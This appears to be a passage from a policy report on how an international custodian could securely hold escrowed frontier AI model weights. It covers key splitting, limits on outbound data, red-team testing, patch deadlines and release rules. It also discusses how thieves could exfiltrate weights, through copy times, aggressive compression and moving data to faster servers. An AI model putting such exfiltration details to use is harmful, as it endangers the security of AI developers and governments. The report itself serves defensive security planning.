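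Host guards make the Kazakh fuel bank affordable, and relying on them is safe partly because Kazakhstan has little reason to steal the fuel. It mines more uranium than any other country and can buy enriched fuel commercially, so it would damage its reputation by seizing the bank and gain little that it couldn't get legally. Almost any host of a frontier model would gain more from copying the weights, and might expect nobody to find out. The host of a weight vault can still provide the outer guards, but it shouldn't control the keys or the inner room.

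The bank is a limited test of escrow too. No country drew on it in its first five years, so the IAEA had not yet had to release fuel against the wishes of a powerful member. There is also little sign that anyone has tried to steal from it.

### Classified information at NATO and the EU

NATO and the EU leave vetting to their members, which accept one another's clearances. Each organization has four levels of secrecy, and people generally need a clearance for all but the lowest. NATO's security office inspects how members protect shared material. The EU's institutions also have their own rules, such as *Security rules for the European External Action Service* (2023), which apply to the EU's diplomatic service.

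This lets thousands of officials from dozens of countries share secrets every day, but it also lets one compromised official or careless ministry expose everyone's information.

Herman Simm's spying was the worst case of this kind in NATO's recent history. He ran the security department of Estonia's defence ministry, which was in charge of protecting NATO secrets and clearing the people who handled them, and the other allies accepted its clearances. In 2009 an Estonian court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison for passing secrets to Russia. During the Cold War, Rainer Rupp spied for East Germany from inside NATO's headquarters for about twelve years, and German investigators identified him only after East Germany had ceased to exist.

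Classified material has also leaked from computers. In 2022 the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias reported that hundreds of classified NATO documents taken from Portugal's armed forces were for sale online. American intelligence had noticed them and told the Portuguese government. According to the newspaper, staff had sent classified files over ordinary connections instead of the isolated, secure military network they should have used.

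In 2018 The New York Times reported that hackers had also got into the EU's diplomatic network through Cyprus and spent about three years copying thousands of cables. Area 1, the American security company that found the breach, blamed China's military. The stolen cables were of low sensitivity, and the EU kept its more secret messages on a separate system. In 2019 the EU's diplomatic service also confirmed signs of a breach of an unclassified network in its Moscow office.

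The EU cases support separating secrets from everyday systems, and the Portuguese case shows how staff can undo that separation. A vault for AI weights has an advantage because nobody needs to email the weights to a colleague to do their daily work.

Shared clearances depend on the members being allies, who have broadly the same enemies, exchange intelligence about suspected spies and can exclude a government that is careless with secrets. A custodian with Russia, China and the United States as members would have none of these advantages, but a smaller group could have some of them. Five of the nine founders in Forethought's plan are already in NATO, and the other four have close security ties with the United States. Such a group could use existing clearances for its vault staff, though a country outside it might see little difference between relying on nine allies and relying on the United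 States.

Even among allies, a custodian should not let one member's clearance office decide alone who can enter the vault. NATO has to trust many such offices because so many people need its documents. A vault might need only a few dozen cleared staff, few enough for a second government to check each one.

### Uranium leaves a gap, but a copied file does not

An inspector can tell when uranium is missing, but not when someone has copied a file. Uranium is also harder to move and misuse than a file. A full cylinder of the bank's fuel weighs nearly three tonnes, so a thief would need lifting gear and a lorry to take it, and then an enrichment plant to make a weapon from it.

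This is a serious objection to treating the bank as proof that an international body can guard weights. It applies less to the inspection records of the OPCW and the IAEA, which, like weights, are information that a thief can copy unnoticed. Those records are in one respect harder to protect than weights, because they are much smaller. A spy can photograph a ten-page inspection report with a phone in under a minute. Compressed weights of 1.4 terabytes hold as much data as about 470,000 three-megabyte photographs, which is far too much for anyone to memorize or copy by hand.

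So a thief inside the vault would have to take a drive or connect something to it. Guards can count drives as inspectors count cylinders. Copying wouldn't change the count, but copying 1.4 terabytes would take about 47 minutes at 500 megabytes a second, a realistic speed for a good portable drive. A custodian cannot measure whether a file has been copied, but it can measure how long anyone was alone with the drive and ensure that no one ever is.

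The IAEA uses seals and cameras at nuclear sites to show whether anyone has opened a container between inspections. The same methods would work on a cabinet of drives holding model weights. They would not help if someone copied the weights before the drives reached the cabinet, or if the people authorized to open it colluded in the theft.

A broken seal on stored model weights also leaves more doubt than one on uranium. An inspector who finds a broken seal on a uranium store can weigh the contents and perhaps establish that nothing is missing. If the seal is on a cabinet of drives, the custodian can check that the files are intact, but someone may still have copied them. Unless camera footage or other records rule out a copy, the custodian would have to tell the supplier that the model may have been stolen.

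## Designing and testing custody of the weights

Nobody can check afterwards whether a thief has copied a file, so a custodian has to make the weights very hard to copy and prove that it has done so before the first model arrives. Its founders must decide whether to keep a sealed copy or a running one, who owns the building, who guards it, who holds the decryption keys and who may authorize a release. They can delegate much of this work, but anyone who takes on part of it also gains some chance to steal the weights or block their release.

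### Five choices

A sealed copy requires the least from the organization, because the state that eventually receives the weights has to find the chips and engineers to run them. With a running copy, the organization has to provide these itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers similar alternatives for a joint project of the United States and its allies. Users could access the model directly over the internet, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country if security was good enough.

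Alternatively, the custodian could hold only the keys to encrypted weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and a national regulator or treaty organization issues the keys needed to run the model. Model locking is meant to slow the release of models, but it could also be used for escrow. Each state would store the encrypted file at home, so releasing the weights from escrow would take minutes and nobody would have to transport a drive. However, a thief who worked for one of those states would already have the file and would need to steal only a 32-byte key.

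Another design divides the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an internationally monitored data centre that performs a small but crucial part of the computation, such as one layer of the model, while computers elsewhere do the rest. If a custodian ran that layer and the state ran the others, neither would have the complete weights. But the state would need a working connection to the custodian whenever it used the model. Someone who stole the other layers might also be able to retrain the missing one for far less than the whole model cost to train.

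The custodian could own its building, rent one or use a room in the supplier's data centre. Owning would give it full control over the building and its repairs, but it would have to pay for construction and wait for it to finish. A landlord would handle the funding and construction, but its engineers would know the power, cooling and fire systems. The supplier's data centre may be the most secure site available, but the supplier's government could order the supplier to lock the custodian out, which is the danger escrow is meant to avoid. For a sealed copy, a good compromise is to rent space in a secure building and build only the inner room. A running copy needs a large data hall, and the custodian would probably depend on a landlord for power and cooling.

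Guarding a vault costs more than its size suggests. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so four posts outside the building would need 19 or 20, more than the fifteen inner staff. If the host state fills the outer posts, as Kazakhstan does at the IAEA's uranium bank, the custodian saves most of that cost and gets officers who can call for armed help, but it then has to assume that the host knows the custodian's routines.

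Whoever holds the keys can decrypt any copy of the weights they can get. If the custodian's staff keep the keys, they can act quickly, but a host state that seized the building could force them to use the keys. If member governments keep the keys, each needs a safe, a trained official and a substitute who can travel at short notice. No release should require a key held by the supplier, because the supplier could then block it by refusing to use the key.

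The authority to release the weights is the hardest of the five to assign. The American cut-off of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, so a board that took a month to decide would have acted after customers had regained access. A director who could decide alone in a day might have permanently released the weights over a short interruption. The founders could have the custodian begin with steps that can be undone, inspecting the recipient's site and preparing the drives on the first day of a cut-off. Releasing the weights can't be undone, so the key holders would do it only if the cut-off lasted, say, fourteen days. Even under that rule, they would have released the weights in June 2026 only days before the department lifted its order.

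If the governments that vote on a release also hold the keys, nobody can open the file without their votes, however much pressure the director is under. A separate panel of arbitrators would probably judge the evidence more fairly than a group of ambassadors, but the key holders might refuse to carry out its decision.

### Splitting the key

Leaving the key with one person is dangerous because a thief can bribe or rob that person, and a fire in one safe could make the file permanently unreadable. Key splitting divides the key among several holders, a set number of whom must act together to use it. Simply cutting the key into five pieces works badly because all five holders would have to turn up. A thief with four pieces of a 256-bit key would also need to guess only about 51 bits, which powerful computers could do.

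Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a better method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, a curve with the formula *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*². With only two points, infinitely many parabolas are still possible. To let any three of five holders recover a key, a computer chooses a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then gives each holder a different point on the curve, called a share.

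Suppose the key is 7 and the computer picks the curve *y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². The five holders receive its heights at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. When the first three holders combine their shares, a computer finds the only parabola through their points and calculates its height at *x* = 0, which is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. The first two alone can work out only that the key is −27 plus the third holder's number, and each possible number gives a different key. Real systems use keys of up to 78 digits and arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

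For a deposit, an offline computer creates a random key, encrypts the weights, writes each share of the key to a separate device and erases the key. The supplier can run this step, since it already has the weights. But a supplier that wanted the escrow to fail could hand out shares that don't work, so the holders should test them by rebuilding the key once before they take them home. For a release, three holders bring their devices to another offline computer, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the file. Splitting the key protects it only while the shares are apart, because anyone who had tampered with either computer could copy the whole key.

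If a key is split among five holders, any three of whom can rebuild it, and thieves have a 0.1 probability of obtaining each share independently of the others, the probability that they get exactly three shares is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, since there are ten ways to choose three holders out of five. Adding the cases of four and five shares raises the total to about 0.009, less than a tenth of the 0.1 risk with a single holder. Thieves who rebuilt the key would still need the encrypted file.

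Shares can also be unavailable when the holders need them. A device may fail, an official may be ill, or a government may refuse to take part. If the probability of that is also 0.1 for each holder, the choice of threshold gives these results:

| Shares needed, out of five | Probability that thieves get the key | Probability that the holders cannot rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
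| 2 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Three balances the risk of theft against the risk of a blocked release, and adding holders can lower both. With nine holders and six shares needed, as in Forethought's plan, the probability of theft falls to about 0.00006 and the probability of a blocked release to about 0.008.

All of this depends on the failures being independent, and a shared software flaw can remove most of the gain. Suppose all five holders keep their shares on the same product, and half of each holder's 0.1 risk comes from a flaw that would expose all of them at once. The probability of losing the key is then about 0.051, six times the earlier figure. If the whole risk comes from the shared flaw, the probability is 0.1, and splitting the key does not reduce the risk of theft.

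Reliance on the same products is a problem in practice. Attack exercises at financial firms found that many used the same security software and service providers, according to *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026), a report by Norway's central bank, Norges Bank. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues addresses this danger by requiring two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one behind the other, on every link between sites. Key holders should likewise use devices from different manufacturers and keep them off any network.

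Politics can also lead several holders to refuse at once. If two of the five holders side with the supplier's government and withhold their shares, the other three must all produce theirs. The probability that they can is 0.9³, or about 0.73, so a legitimate release would fail more than a quarter of the time. The founders should ensure that no group of close allies holds three of the five shares, because such a group could release the weights alone or block every release.

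Holders can replace a lost share by choosing a new random curve for the same key and issuing a new set of shares. If they destroy the old shares, this also stops a thief who steals one share a year, because shares from different sets can't be combined to recover the key.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The draft SL5 standard's limit on outgoing data works even against an undetected intruder because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, no attacker can steal more data than leaves the building.

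Copying an illustrative 2-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) at 100 megabits per second takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. An intruder who started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would have the whole model by Sunday afternoon.

To lose less than 1% of the file even if an intruder stays unnoticed for 70 days, as the ICRC's did, the custodian would have to limit outgoing data to about 26 kilobits per second, which is slower than an old telephone modem. One per cent of the file is 160 billion bits, and 70 days is about 6 million seconds. If the custodian could show that it always finds intruders within seven days, it could raise the limit tenfold.

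A limit of 26 kilobits per second lets out about 550 words of uncompressed English each second, enough for eleven people at a time if the model writes 50 words a second for each. Even compressing the text tenfold would raise the number only to about 110, far too few for the ministries and hospitals of dozens of countries. A larger service would need a higher limit and would have to rely more on quick detection.

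The calculation is also too generous to the defender, because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) deals with thieves who compress the weights before sending them out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that weights are generally harder to compress than text, which favours the custodian. But if a thief could reduce the file to a tenth of its size and still have a useful model, copying it at 100 megabits per second would take under four and a half hours, and the custodian's limit would have to be 2.6 kilobits per second.

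Some measures can make a tight limit more bearable. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's working notes from its answers before the answers leave the protected area. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable model could send only very short answers to questions from a weaker model outside, which would write the full text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting messages out only in reply to outside requests, so that malicious code on the server can't start a transfer by itself. The custodian would combine this with identity checks on everyone who can send requests.

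*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also proposes limiting traffic between machines inside the data centre. Otherwise an intruder could move the weights to a server with a faster connection and send them out from there.

Limiting the rate of outbound data doesn't protect keys, because even at 26 kilobits per second, a 256-bit key can be sent out in about a hundredth of a second. The keys therefore have to stay offline.

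### A running copy

A model's weights must be decrypted while it runs, so their main technical protection at that point is confidential computing, which processes them in a sealed-off area of the processor that the rest of the computer cannot read. The chip can also prove to an outsider which program it is running. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues note in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that this lets companies run closed models on hardware they do not own while keeping control of the weights. A supplier might be more willing to lend a model to a custodian on those terms.

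The technology isn't ready to be trusted that much. Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems, and a lack of common standards for verifying that different makers' chips are secure. Organizations are also unsure how to investigate an incident when they can't look inside the protected area. Today's commercial chips aren't built to resist physical attacks, and a host state that could enter the building would be well placed to try one.

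### The moment of release

Releasing the weights removes several protections at once. The holders combine their shares, a computer decrypts the file, and people the custodian has never vetted take charge of the model. They are probably in a hurry, because the supplier has just cut off the services they depend on. A spy agency that couldn't get into the vault could wait for a release, or try to trigger one by making an ordinary outage look like a cut-off.

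The custodian cannot take the weights back after releasing them. Some researchers have tried to publish weights in a form that people can use but not fully extract. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined one prominent scheme, TaylorMLP, and found ways to extract weights it was supposed to protect. The paper also found that such schemes generally offer only informal guarantees. A custodian should therefore assume that whoever receives the weights can copy them.

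The recipient then has a running copy to protect. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Moonshot's guidance for Kimi K3, which recommends groups of 64 or more AI chips. The recipient has to protect those chips, the accounts that control them, the drives the model arrived on and any version it trains further. It also needs its own vetted staff and a limit on outgoing data.

Few states could have this ready within two weeks of a cut-off. The custodian should inspect possible recipients every year and release weights only to sites that have already passed. It could also release them to one data centre that several members share, rather than to each member separately. The members would have to agree on who runs it, but thieves would have one new target instead of five.

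### A trial with dummy weights

Before it accepts a frontier model, the custodian should rehearse the whole process with a file that nobody would mind losing, ideally a model that anyone can already download, such as Kimi K3. Random numbers would work poorly because they can't be compressed and nobody could check that the released model works. The supplier could alter a few weights in each copy so that investigators could trace a leak.

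The trial should last several months and include ordinary disruptions, such as a power cut, a public holiday and a key holder who misses a flight. It should end with a release to a real recipient, who has to get the model running.

The custodian fails if the file's digital fingerprint has changed, if camera footage shows anyone alone with a drive, or if a discarded drive still holds readable data. It also fails if three key holders together can't open the file, or if two are enough to open it. A recipient who receives the file but cannot run it also fails, and shouldn't be on the list for a real release.

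A successful trial shows that the procedures work and that the staff follow them. It provides little evidence that the weights would be safe from the best-equipped thieves, because no intelligence agency would reveal its best methods to steal a model it could download for free.

### Independent red teams

European banks already undergo the kind of security test a custodian would need. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published the framework for these tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and 20 countries have adopted it. According to the ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?*, one team studies who might attack the institution and how. A red team then imitates those attackers, while a team from the public authority checks that the test meets the rules. Inside the institution, only a small control team knows about the test, so the defenders react as they would to a real attack. Organizations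 in any critical sector can use the framework.

The TIBER framework grew out of a Dutch programme that began in 2016. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019) reports that the attack phase lasts twelve weeks and that a whole test in the pilot round took six to nine months. The red team comes from outside the institution and may use physical and human methods as well as digital ones. If the outer defences delay the team for too long, the institution can give it access further inside, so that the test also covers what happens after a break-in. That would be valuable for a custodian, which needs to know how far an intruder with a guard's badge or an administrator's password could get.

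Norges Bank finds that banks' security is consistently high in systems that face the internet but not always in the systems behind them, where an attacker may be able to move from one system to another. Firms buy expensive security products but don't adapt them well enough to their own networks, which can give the firms a false sense of security.

The British equivalent, CBEST, produced similar findings. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests in which red teams used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. Each tactic was a single step, such as stealing a password, rather than a full break-in, and the report doesn't give the number of failed attempts. The weaknesses included unpatched systems, poor separation between parts of a network and difficulty detecting data leaving the network. The UN had similar problems in 2019, and large banks generally have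 far more money for security than the UN.

Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a seminar on financial regulation, credits the tests with improving security across the sector and suggests extending them to other sectors. The claim that they improved security is informed opinion, not the result of comparing institutions before and after testing, but it is plausible because a test gives managers a specific list of things to fix.

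A custodian could not simply copy the TIBER-EU framework, whose tests have no pass or fail because they are meant to help the institution learn. The Dutch central bank, DNB, issues an attestation after a test, but it certifies the quality of the test, not the security of the institution. DNB also kept the early tests separate from its supervisory work, because banks might otherwise have avoided daring tests for fear of the consequences. Since a supplier needs a clear answer about whether to hand over a model, the custodian could hold a confidential test first, repair what it finds, and then undergo a test by a second red team with a pass mark.

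It should put basic security in place before either test. DNB and Bundesbank's *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?* explains that an institution needs a base level of protection to benefit from testing. Without it, the testers mostly report problems that an ordinary audit would have found for less money.

The pass mark could be based on flags, the testers' term for targets agreed in advance. The ECB (2025) expects a test summary to record which flags the red team captured, what the defenders noticed, what help the testers received and why successful attacks worked. A custodian might set four flags: a manager's email, the delivery schedule, one key share and the dummy weights. Losing the email would be embarrassing but acceptable in a first test, while losing the key share or the dummy weights should mean failure. The custodian should also fail if the defenders notice the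 intrusion but nobody has the authority to stop it, or if a weakness from the previous test is still open. The Bank of England advises firms to check that a repair works and reduces their exposure, not only that it was carried out.

A custodian would have to run tests more often than banks do. EU law requires designated financial institutions to run a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, according to MyBusinessFuture's *DORA Threat-Led-Penetration-Tests Q1 2026* (2026). A custodian that received a new model every three or four months would receive nine to twelve models in three years. It would be more sensible to test every year and after any major change to the building or network.

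Even a demanding test would be much weaker than an attack by the adversaries the custodian should worry about most. SL4 should withstand 100 specialists with a year and $10 million, which a commercial team working for twelve weeks cannot match. Passing would therefore be good evidence for SL3 but only weak evidence for SL4. Experts consulted for a paper by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security, which suggests that the field still lacks good ones. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming. The members could ask their own intelligence services to test the vault instead, but a service that found a weakness might keep it secret for later use.

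The custodian's location would also affect who could oversee its tests. The Netherlands and Austria, which host the OPCW and the IAEA, have adopted TIBER-EU and have national teams that oversee tests. Switzerland is not on the ECB's list of adopters. Because the custodian would have immunity wherever it was based, nobody could force it to undergo a test, so the founding agreement would have to require one. The custodian would also have to protect the results as carefully as the weights, since they would reveal weaknesses that a thief could exploit.

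### Deadlines and reports

Between tests, members need requirements they can check every month. The founders would have to choose the numbers themselves. These are reasonable starting points:

| Requirement | Possible deadline | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Install a patch for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, or disconnect the system | 24 hours, including weekends | The system is still online and unpatched on the second day |
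| Install other critical patches on connected systems | 14 days | Staff cannot say which machines still need the patch |
| Detect a red team in the office network | 7 days | The testers have to reveal themselves |
| Detect an intruder near a running copy | Before 1% of the file could have left | Nobody can say how much data went out |
| Warn the supplier of a suspected breach | 4 hours | The custodian waits until it is certain |
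| Repair a serious weakness found in a test | 60 days, followed by a retest | The next red team uses the same weakness |

The patching deadlines are strict by most organizations' standards, but a custodian would run few systems. As AI leaves less time for patching, the founders should be able to shorten the deadlines without renegotiating the treaty.

A deadline for detecting intrusions is of little use unless someone measures whether the custodian meets it. Real intrusions are too rare to provide that measurement, and the custodian may never learn about the ones it missed. Red-team exercises start at a known time, so the members can count the days until detection. Thiergart and colleagues also call for regular tests of whether data can leave the protected area. The custodian could run these much more often than a full exercise.

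The duty to report should cover near misses as well as confirmed breaches. The custodian may see no significance in an unexplained alarm at the vault or a stranger asking a guard about shift times, but a supplier that has seen the same thing may recognize it as important. Gekker and colleagues recommend a dedicated body through which AI companies and governments could share such reports, and they warn that the body's own systems would be a valuable target. The custodian could join, but it should leave details of its vault out of its reports.

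Members can test this duty cheaply by planting a false alarm at 3 a.m. on a public holiday and timing how long the custodian takes to call the supplier's duty officer. The custodian fails if its staff wait for the director to consult a lawyer before they call. In a real breach, the clearest failure would be for the supplier to learn of it from a newspaper.

### Grounds for taking the weights back

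The agreement should say when the custodian must give up the weights. Good grounds would include losing a key share or the dummy weights in a second test, missing the same deadline repeatedly, hiding a breach, refusing inspectors entry, and running out of money for guards. A new law that let the host state enter the vault should also count.

An independent panel should decide, within a fixed time, whether the custodian's security is adequate. The supplier would want to decide for itself, but if it could demand the weights back whenever it was dissatisfied with security, its government could order it to do so the day before a cut-off, which would undermine the purpose of escrow. While the panel considered the case, the custodian would accept no new models and nobody could remove the existing ones. If the panel found against the custodian, the weights could go to a second vault that had already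 passed the same tests. They would return to the supplier only if no such vault existed.

The opposite danger is that nobody uses the power. Governments that had spent years setting up a custodian might excuse one missed deadline after another. To prevent that, the agreement could make some consequences automatic. For example, new deposits could stop as soon as the custodian failed a test and resume when it passed a retest.

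Taking the weights back prevents future thefts from that vault but cannot undo earlier ones. The panel must therefore be able to act on a failed test or a missed deadline, without waiting for evidence of a break-in.
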